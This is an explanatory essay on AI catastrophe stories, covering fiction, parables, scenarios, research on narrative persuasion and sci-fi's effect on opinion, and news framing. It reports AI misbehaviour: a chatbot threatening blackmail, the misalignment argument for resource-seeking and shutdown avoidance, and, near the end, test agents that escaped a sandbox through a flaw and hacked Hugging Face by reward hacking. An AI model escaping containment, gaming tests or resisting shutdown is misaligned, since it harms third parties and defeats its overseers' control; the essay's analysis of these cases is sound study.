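# Stories of AI catastrophe: how they shape public awareness, and when they pass off one side as a debate

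## What counts as a story of AI catastrophe

A story of AI catastrophe is an invented or factual account in which artificial intelligence (AI) harms a whole civilisation, at worst causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI here means computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, such as making decisions or translating languages. People have told such stories on stage, in novels, films and newspapers and, more recently, in long online forecasts that date the events they predict.

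The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, treats fiction and non-fiction about AI as parts of one "narrative ecosystem" that influences how researchers develop the technology, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it. Critics also object that some stories of AI catastrophe are unfair because they look like a debate but present only one side. Both claims depend a good deal on which kind of story is meant.

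### Five forms

It helps to sort stories about AI by what the teller wants the audience to believe about the real world. The Royal Society divides them into fictional and non-fictional, which is too coarse here because a writer can invent every event in a story and still offer it as a forecast.

**Fiction for entertainment** makes no claims about the real world, but audiences can evidently draw claims from it anyway. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid his fictional robots to harm people, exist to generate plots. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in literature, calls them a storytelling device and finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

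**The parable** is a short invented tale with a general point. In the best-known one about AI, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable system whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The paperclips are only an example of the general claim that a system, if powerful enough, could destroy us while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. To resist the parable, a reader has to find a relevant difference between the tale and the real case, for instance that real systems do not have one fixed goal.

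**The scenario** is a dated, detailed story of a possible future, offered as a forecast or a warning. *AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, is an example. Scenario writers claim much more than the teller of a parable does, since they hold that events of roughly this kind, in roughly this order, are likely enough to plan for. Readers can check the predictions as the dates pass. A scenario meant purely as a warning is harder to check, because if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the reason may be that people heeded the warning.

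**A documentary** shows real people and what they said, but their claims may still be wrong. Footage of an interviewee predicting the end of humanity shows only that the person made the prediction. The director also chose whom to film and what to cut.

**The news report** makes the narrowest claim, that something happened or somebody said something on a particular day. It is also an old form of AI catastrophe story. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) describes how British newspapers covered the first electronic computers after the Second World War. One article warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Alan Turing had designed, went on public display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

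These forms often mix. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* as the occasion for a newspaper article about the real prospects of AI. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it", so readers saw a picture of a killer robot alongside the factual claims.

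### From *R.U.R.* to the online scenarios

Intelligent machines are much older in literature than their rebellion. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, start with the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help in his forge, and they note that the machines of classical stories mostly stood for simple hopes: a servant who obeys, a soldier who never tires. The darker line runs through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature is flesh, and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose citizens ban machinery for fear of what it will become. Turing had Butler's novel in mind when he said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The works that fixed the plot in the public mind came later:

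- *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by Karel Čapek: a factory sells artificial workers, or "robots", to the whole world, until they revolt and kill every human but one.
- *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones: a future United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world to keep the peace.
- *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968): HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew when they plan to disconnect it.
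- *The Terminator* (1984): a defence network called Skynet, having started a nuclear war against humanity, sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of the resistance leader.
- *The Matrix* (1999): a programmer discovers that his world is a simulation, which occupies human minds while machines farm human bodies for energy.
- *Ex Machina* (2014): a humanoid robot wins the sympathy of the young man who has come to test her, escapes, and leaves him locked in.

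The most recent stories are the online scenarios of 2025 and 2026. They read more like chronicles than dramas, with dated steps, and are set in companies, data centres and government offices.

Cave and Dihal match the plots to their times: *R.U.R.* to the production line and mechanised war, HAL to the space race, and Skynet to the rise of the internet. The last match is loose, because few people outside universities and the military had used the internet in 1984, and Skynet, like Colossus, begins as a machine for running nuclear weapons. *R.U.R.* also differs from its reputation. Čapek thought of it as partly a comedy, and he ended it with two robots who fall in love and inherit the earth. Critics took it for a work of despair, perhaps because the English version had lost much of the final act.

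Benevolent machines have appeared throughout, from C-3PO in *Star Wars* to the android child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. But Cave and Dihal judge the story of rebellion to be the most potent.

### How the researchers' worry differs from a robot uprising

The cryptographer Matthew Green once described part of the AI safety community as people who "saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner responded to the remark in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, after an open letter in March 2023 had called for a pause in AI development. He argues that history has very few examples of a technology that nearly ended the world, so experts and laypeople use the examples that come easily to mind, which are films. Psychologists call this habit availability. Drezner doesn't measure the effect, but his argument explains why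 people who fear something quite unlike Terminator's Skynet keep having to talk about it.

The feared catastrophe has two main ingredients, misalignment and superintelligence. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions of users, communities or society as a whole. It gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", although no one had intended such an output. According to the report, it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow a loss of control. *Superintelligence* means an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task.

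The worry begins with how developers train modern AI systems. They reward outputs that score well instead of writing out a system's aims line by line, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. A system can learn to exploit the difference between the two, and early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback they get. Suppose training leaves a system with an aim slightly different from the one its developers intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and almost none can be achieved after a shutdown, so the system has reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. People would notice and correct this in a weak system, but they may be unable to if the system is a superintelligence.

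Every step is open to dispute. Trained systems may not have stable aims, superintelligence may be distant or impossible, and people may catch the fault in time. Misalignment is also only one way humans could lose control of AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that the literature often ties loss of control closely to misalignment, and holds that it could happen in many other ways.

Unlike *The Terminator*, the argument does not depend on machines hating people. Hawking wrote in 2015, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the ants drown. The argument also does not require the machine to become self-aware. It does not require a long war either, because a much more capable opponent would probably win or fail quickly.

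The AI in a catastrophe story doesn't need a body. The Royal Society says films give it one because people take the human as the model of an intelligent being and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because film and television need something for an actor to play.

The contrast is weaker for some of the older works. Colossus rules the world because its makers told it to prevent war and ruling is an effective way to do that, which is almost a textbook case of misalignment. Skynet attacks because it regards people as a threat to its existence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says misalignment could produce behaviours such as resistance to shutdown. *R.U.R.* is the furthest from misalignment, because its robots are an underclass rising against the people they serve.

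### The hopes and fears that recur

Catastrophe is one of several themes in writing about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of living much longer (immortality) is paired with the fear of losing one's identity (inhumanity), and the hope of a life free of work (ease) with the fear of becoming redundant (obsolescence). The hope that machines will fulfil every desire (gratification) is paired with the fear that people will no longer need each other (alienation), and the hope of power over others (dominance) with the fear that machines will turn on their owners (uprising).

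On this account, control determines whether a hope turns into its corresponding fear. The Royal Society describes a separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which also found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI.

The classification is based on works, so it cannot show how many people know or believe these stories. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI read one sentence describing each hope and fear and said whether they had come across the idea, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true.

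| Idea | Gist of the sentence | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine could let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We over-rely on machines, which replace us | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
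| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We come to prefer AI to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | AI gives our military smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, although Cave and colleagues had meant it as a wholly pleasant prospect.

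The uprising figures need care because the sentence respondents read doesn't mention an uprising. It says that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which a researcher worried about misalignment could accept. So the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily picturing armed robots. The survey also did not ask where people had encountered each idea, beyond "in the media or in conversation". When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction; Spielberg's film came up six times and *The Terminator* twice. The survey was conducted in Britain before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI system.

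### Three ways in which one side can pass for a debate

Many stories of AI catastrophe include an argument between someone who warns of the danger and someone who doubts it. Critics who call such an argument one-sided may mean any of three different things.

In an author-controlled dialogue, one writer supplies every speaker's words, so the doubter can raise only the objections that the writer has thought of and cares to include. In an invented example, a sceptic says, "A machine has no reason to want my house," and an engineer replies, "Neither had the motorway." The writer chose the objection, the reply and where to stop. Someone who thought the danger imaginary could use the same device and let the sceptic speak last.

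**Two camps that share a premise are presented as the full range of opinion.** Here the speakers are real and choose their own words, and they may disagree bitterly. The usual pairing is of "doomers", who expect AI catastrophe, with "boosters", who promote fast AI progress; both labels are informal and often hostile. For example, one panel guest might say, "Superintelligence will be here in three years, and it will kill us," and the other might reply, "It will be here in three years, and it will cure cancer." The panel leaves out the computer scientist who doesn't expect superintelligence in three years. Giving the sceptic's part to an actual sceptic would change the written dialogue a great deal, but it wouldn't broaden this panel unless the sceptic also doubted the three-year forecast.

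**False balance gives equal time to positions with unequal support.** Researchers have measured it in news coverage. Suppose that 98 of every 100 specialists agree with Professor Lund that a chatbot cannot launch missiles. A presenter gives Lund two minutes and gives the same to Mr Crane, who says it already has, so listeners hear one voice on each side. To accuse a programme on AI catastrophe of false balance, a critic would need to know how informed opinion divides, and it is less clearly one-sided than in this example. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some experts call a loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to matter.

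## How films and novels change what people believe about AI

Suppose a woman watches *The Terminator*. She pictures herself in the chase and doesn't ask whether a defence network like Skynet could do what it does in the film. A few days later, a pollster asks her whether armies should have weapons that choose their own targets. She knows very little about such weapons, so she relies on the first example that comes to mind, the film, and says no, even though she doesn't believe in Skynet.

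People who worry about the influence of films think, roughly, that a viewer becomes absorbed in the story, comes away with an example that is easy to recall, and uses it to judge real AI. Psychologists have decent experimental evidence for the first step. The evidence for the last step, that the film changes how she judges AI, is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

### Absorption in a story

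Psychologists call this absorption *narrative transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a mixture of mental images, emotion and focused attention, and propose that it is one way stories change beliefs. They wrote a questionnaire to measure it. According to OnFiction (2014), a blog about the psychology of fiction, eleven of its statements are general ("I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it") and four concern images from the particular story, such as that of Katie, a girl whom a psychiatric patient kills in "Murder in the Mall".

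In the first experiment, with 97 people, readers who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs that fitted it, such as beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. They also thought better of its main characters. In the second, with 69 people, absorbed readers found fewer passages that rang untrue. This fits the idea that absorbed readers argue less with a story because picturing it leaves them little attention for doing so.

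So far this is only a correlation. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more absorbing because of that fear. To address this, Green and Brock ran a later experiment in which they gave readers different instructions on how to read. Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story's beliefs, which is much better evidence that absorption helps persuade readers.

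It also made little difference whether they labelled a story as fact or fiction. *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a post on a University of Cambridge literature blog, says the theory covers any story, true or invented. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, cite half a dozen earlier studies in which fiction shifted beliefs about the real world. It is less clear how long the shift lasts. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research, say that a story changes people "at least temporarily".

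Realism seems to matter too, although this evidence is also correlational. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 undergraduates read about a gay man who attends a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. The realism may have caused the absorption, or the reverse.

None of these stories was about AI. People read them as texts in a study, and the researchers asked about beliefs close to the plot. A belief about AI policy is further from the plot of *The Terminator*. Fiction can also change a different attitude from the one people expect. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence that it lowered trust in politics or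 people's sense that they could influence it, though critics often suspect such fiction of making audiences cynical.

### The film as a false memory of the future

After watching a film, people rely on availability, the habit Drezner described of reasoning from easily remembered examples. This is usually reasonable because common things tend to be easy to remember, but it misleads people when a film has made an event that never happened easy to remember.

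Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he doesn't welcome Hollywood's help. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he complains that more than half the time, when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he hears is a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He uses "generalising from fictional evidence" to mean treating invented events as observations about the world.

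Yudkowsky accepts that viewers don't think the films are true. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But he says they reason as though the events had happened on a planet much like ours, and then ask whether the same will happen here. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. He once caught himself reasoning this way. Someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware before realising that he was defending the abilities of a fictional man.

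Yudkowsky's first objection to using stories as forecasts is that they cannot express probabilities. He illustrates it with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft holds a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus with 45% probability. A novel like that would be unreadable, so a novelist has to choose one object even when a forecaster could say "I don't know". Plots are also meant to entertain. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that no one makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without a fight, although that may be far more probable than a war that human heroes win.

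The second objection is that a film determines which question people ask before they have weighed any evidence. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, rather than telling him it will be like one of them. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. When people start from *The Matrix*, they argue about who would win the war between humans and machines and don't ask how many different kinds of mind an AI might have.

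To show how much this skips, Yudkowsky uses the bit, the unit of information. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim, or halves the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one object from about a million (2^20). He treats the claim that AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Someone with 98 bits of evidence for it has narrowed the possibilities to about four and can sensibly ask whether this is the right one. Another seven bits would put the odds at about 32 to 1 in favour, or 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the question sensible, and someone who opens a discussion with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has gathered none of it.

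The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody can count the possible futures. Yudkowsky's argument still allows a story to suggest a possibility that readers then examine on its merits. A parable like Bostrom's paperclip tale can also present an argument, whose soundness doesn't depend on whether the factory exists. He objects only to treating the story itself as evidence. The rule applies equally to cheerful stories and to stories by people who share his fears, and critics have since used it against one of his own dialogues.

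His evidence is weaker for how much damage films do. He reasons that if a glimpse of a single word can influence probability estimates, a two-hour film must do great damage. But other researchers have failed to reproduce many of the priming experiments of that period, in which a brief reminder supposedly changed people's judgements. His evidence about films comes from his own conversations.

### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

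Yudkowsky also mentions the "burdensome details" that every story contains. These can make a story very unlikely to come true even when each detail is likely. Suppose a story has ten plot points, each with an 80% chance of coming true regardless of the others. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such points, it is about 1%.

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't make it more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky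 and Kahneman called this the conjunction effect. People judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts because the added detail makes the whole fit together better.

Another of their tests is closer to the scenarios that people write about AI. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A different group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. An invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. In the same way, a novelist who explains how the machines got hold of the missiles makes the catastrophe easier for readers to imagine.

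The 11% figure is for a story with ten independent plot points, each with an 80% chance. Plot points are rarely independent, because in a competent story each event makes the next one likelier. We should therefore multiply the chances of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, and if those are 95%, the ten-point story has a 60% chance. The 11% also applies to only one story. Suppose a thousand different stories end in catastrophe, no two of them can come true together, and each has a chance of one in ten thousand. The chance that one of them comes true is then 10%. Someone can therefore dismiss every detail of *The Terminator* and consistently keep worrying about AI, though vivid details don't make that worry well founded.

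### Do people who watch science fiction fear AI more?

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and describe the results on Good Authority, a website about politics. They asked people which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" increased opposition to the weapons.

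Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But a small group who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first.

Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so any effect of the order is experimental. They did not control who watched science fiction, and they relied on respondents to report how much they watched. People who distrust machines may simply enjoy films in which machines go wrong. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder on people who had known *The Terminator* for decades. If the film had already changed their minds in the 1980s, both halves of the sample would have shared that change, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

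Still, when Young and Carpenter let respondents explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and the rest gave moral, philosophical and tactical objections. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter had already used an earlier survey to argue that campaign groups were channelling public concern about these weapons rather than manufacturing it. However, the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, as "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He and Carpenter could both be right, because a film can give specialists a shared vocabulary without making the public more afraid.

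Surveys about AI in general also find less influence from entertainment than one might expect. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans from the spring of 2020. When asked what AI can do, 228 respondents (19%) ticked "take over the world" and 624 (51%) ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI can take over the world.

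Nader and colleagues found that people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to believe AI could take over the world, by a ratio of 1.3, but the difference is small. Of the 455 people who found the depictions realistic, 108 (24%) held that belief, compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19%). The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. A standard chi-square test on those two groups alone gives about 0.19, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The p-values may differ because the published one also includes people who answered neither way.

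Even if the link is real, it could run in either direction. Someone who already thinks AI could seize power will naturally find a film about it more realistic. People who found entertainment realistic were also much more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI, with a ratio of 2.8, which is odd if films mainly frighten people. Respondents may have had different films in mind. Only 35% called the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, compared with 54% for *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

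In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) improved on one-time surveys by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, publicly funding and banning it. Watching science fiction predicted neither people's support in March nor how it had changed by the autumn.

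The researchers also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% named science fiction, and 35 people named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. Regular viewers of the genre were more likely to name it, which is consistent with the availability heuristic. But in this survey, they were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger out of control, and people who named a film supported AI about as much as people who didn't.

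Science fiction did make a difference in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among regular science-fiction viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, led fans to dismiss the menacing films, while people kept bringing those films up in conversation. This is guesswork, because they didn't record the conversations or the titles. The combinations also explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

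Following people over time rules out some explanations that a single survey can't, but it isn't an experiment, so something else about the fans who talk a lot about technology could have turned them against AI during 2020. An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues describe, gives some evidence that combinations matter. Participants saw pictures of either menacing AI, such as Skynet, or friendly robots, along with text that presented AI as a danger or as progress. Support for AI was lowest when a menacing picture came with the text about danger, and highest when a friendly one came with the text about progress.

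### A risk can feel close without changing policy views

Showing people a picture of Skynet, or asking them about films they saw years ago, is a poor substitute for giving them a story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) helped people write one, though their study was not about AI. Their program asks a person about their circumstances, then begins a story in which a future event disrupts that person's life. The person continues the story while the program offers short suggestions.

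The first experiment had 1,007 participants and was about American science funding. In the story, the participant has to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government has cut the grants that train specialists. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write such a story, read an expert's story on the same subject, or use the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Then they measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and how much participants supported policies against it.

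The results below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. As a rough guide, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
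| Policy views, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount. Views on satellite policy also shifted a good deal, but views on science funding barely changed. Because people were assigned at random, the difference in how close the risks felt was caused by the story and not by the kind of people who like such stories.

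The reason the two subjects differ is less certain. Ashkinaze and colleagues think most people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. But the researchers also changed the questions between the experiments, and they did not vary how settled people's opinions were. If their explanation is right and carries over to AI, films were more likely to change views about AI policy when few people had any than they will be now that AI is in the news every day.

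One participant complained that the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others became so caught up in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. That could easily happen with a film, since a viewer can spend two hours watching one woman escape from a robot without forming any view on arms treaties.

All these findings come from measurements taken immediately after six or seven minutes of writing, so we can't infer from them how a favourite film affects someone's beliefs over twenty years.

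### Viewers who know that it is fiction

Some researchers think it is wrong to see viewers as impressionable. Jenny Kitzinger, who studies the media in Britain, found that most people did not take science-fiction films about biotechnology as a simple guide to what would happen. In focus groups, she and Hughes found that people used fiction as "shorthand", a quick way to refer to an idea that everyone in the room would recognise. On this view, saying that something is "like *Frankenstein*" doesn't mean confusing fiction with reality, any more than calling a difficult choice a Catch-22 does.

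*Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes similar results. It argues that researchers who worry about portrayals of science have often analysed the films and ignored the audience. Studies of audiences found that people handled their sources critically. For example, students learning about human genetics drew on magazines, fiction and textbooks and, in Michael and Carter's words, "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts".

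This summary of Kitzinger's work comes from Vicsek and Pinter's *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). They agree with her about belief but think films may limit people in another way. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. None studied a technical subject. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely they were, and asked separately what the student expected.

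Students described bad futures with robot dictatorships and wars between humans and machines, and about a third of them used a film as shorthand, sometimes as the whole answer: "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare, smart homes and robots that do the washing-up, which is the hope that Cave and Dihal call "ease". Only a few students mentioned a positive example from science fiction, and more than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

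Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but hugely exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of programs like ChatGPT.

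These interviews document how students talk, but they are weak evidence that films are the reason, because they had no comparison group that had grown up without *The Terminator*. Good futures may be harder to describe anyway, because a story needs something to go wrong. Several students gave this as the reason films are so gloomy. The sample was also small, young and educated.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts who thought that dramatic stories about superintelligence distract people from present problems. One pointed out that such stories are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk. This argument from availability rests on the experts' opinion, not on any measurement of what the public neglects. Vicsek and Pinter worry instead that people lack a detailed picture of a future they would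 want to work towards.

Films may also make people take the danger less seriously. A few of the Budapest students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI in reaction. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study of AI in healthcare, one participant recalled first learning about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which had left the impression that AI belonged to "a fantasy world".

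## How news reports frame the danger

Unlike people watching a film about Skynet, newspaper readers expect the events in a report to have happened, and they often have no other account to compare it with. Even a reporter who writes nothing false has to decide which fact goes in the headline, which expert to call, what picture to use and what to compare the event with. These choices make up the report's *frame*. They emphasize some things over others, and so suggest what the problem is and who should act.

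Suppose a man ends up in hospital after taking a chatbot's advice about his medicine. "Chatbot's advice poisons man" suggests a faulty product that a regulator should deal with. "Man trusted chatbot over his doctor" suggests a foolish customer. "AI turns on its user" suggests a machine that meant to harm him, and it's hard to say who should deal with that. The communication researcher Dietram Scheufele has studied framing for almost three decades. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), he describes it as the way people present information, as distinct from the information itself. His example is American conservatives who talk about "energy independence" instead of "climate change" and, he says, end up with identical policies.

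Frames can change opinions about AI, at least briefly. In the experiment with menacing and friendly pictures described earlier, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. The pictures made no difference on their own. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, point out that audiences rarely adopt a frame completely, and that its effect depends on their education, values and knowledge of the subject.

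### One break-in, five headlines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI program that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it relaxed their safety restrictions and ran them in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a likely source of answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

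Engadget's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* begins by comparing the story to the plot of a *Terminator* film, then adds, "Except it just happened for real." According to the line under the headline, the models acted "without human input". Readers learn in the next two paragraphs that OpenAI had instructed the models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and had weakened their guardrails. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI told the models to attack but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The full article will leave readers picturing a test that OpenAI failed to contain, but people who stop at the headline will picture an AI with ambitions of its own.

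An article can open with a film comparison and still explain the cause well. *AI agents on the loose* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, also starts with a science-fiction film and describes the models breaking out of a "digital cage", but its explanation is better than Engadget's. It attributes the break-in to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the testers didn't intend. This is a small, real example of the gap between a score and what developers want, which is where the worry about misalignment begins.

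The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing* mentions no film and sticks closely to the two companies' statements. Its headline, though, describes OpenAI as rogue rather than the software. The Media Line also reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a freely available Chinese model, because safety guardrails on leading American models prevented the company from using those models to analyse the attacker's credentials. A headline about that would have made this a story about safety rules hindering the defenders.

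The outlets disagreed about what Hugging Face was to OpenAI. IO+ called it a "partner". On the technology site BGR, *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) called it a "rival", which makes the break-in sound like industrial sabotage. SC Media UK, a security trade publication, put "attacker" in quotation marks in the title of *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. No robot took part, but the file name of the article's lead image is "ai-agent-robot".

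Engadget and The Media Line quoted only OpenAI and Hugging Face. Neither article includes an outside researcher who might say that the danger is greater than OpenAI admits or smaller than the headline suggests. The choice of sources also affects who seems responsible for a remedy. In Engadget's report, Hugging Face recommends using AI for defence, and OpenAI recommends stronger safeguards alongside more capable models. Both may be right, but readers won't learn that someone other than an AI company might have to act.

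### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Five articles about one hack are weak evidence about the news in general. To study the news more broadly, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect many articles and label each one according to fixed rules. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. With so much to label, researchers now often use a language model to do it.

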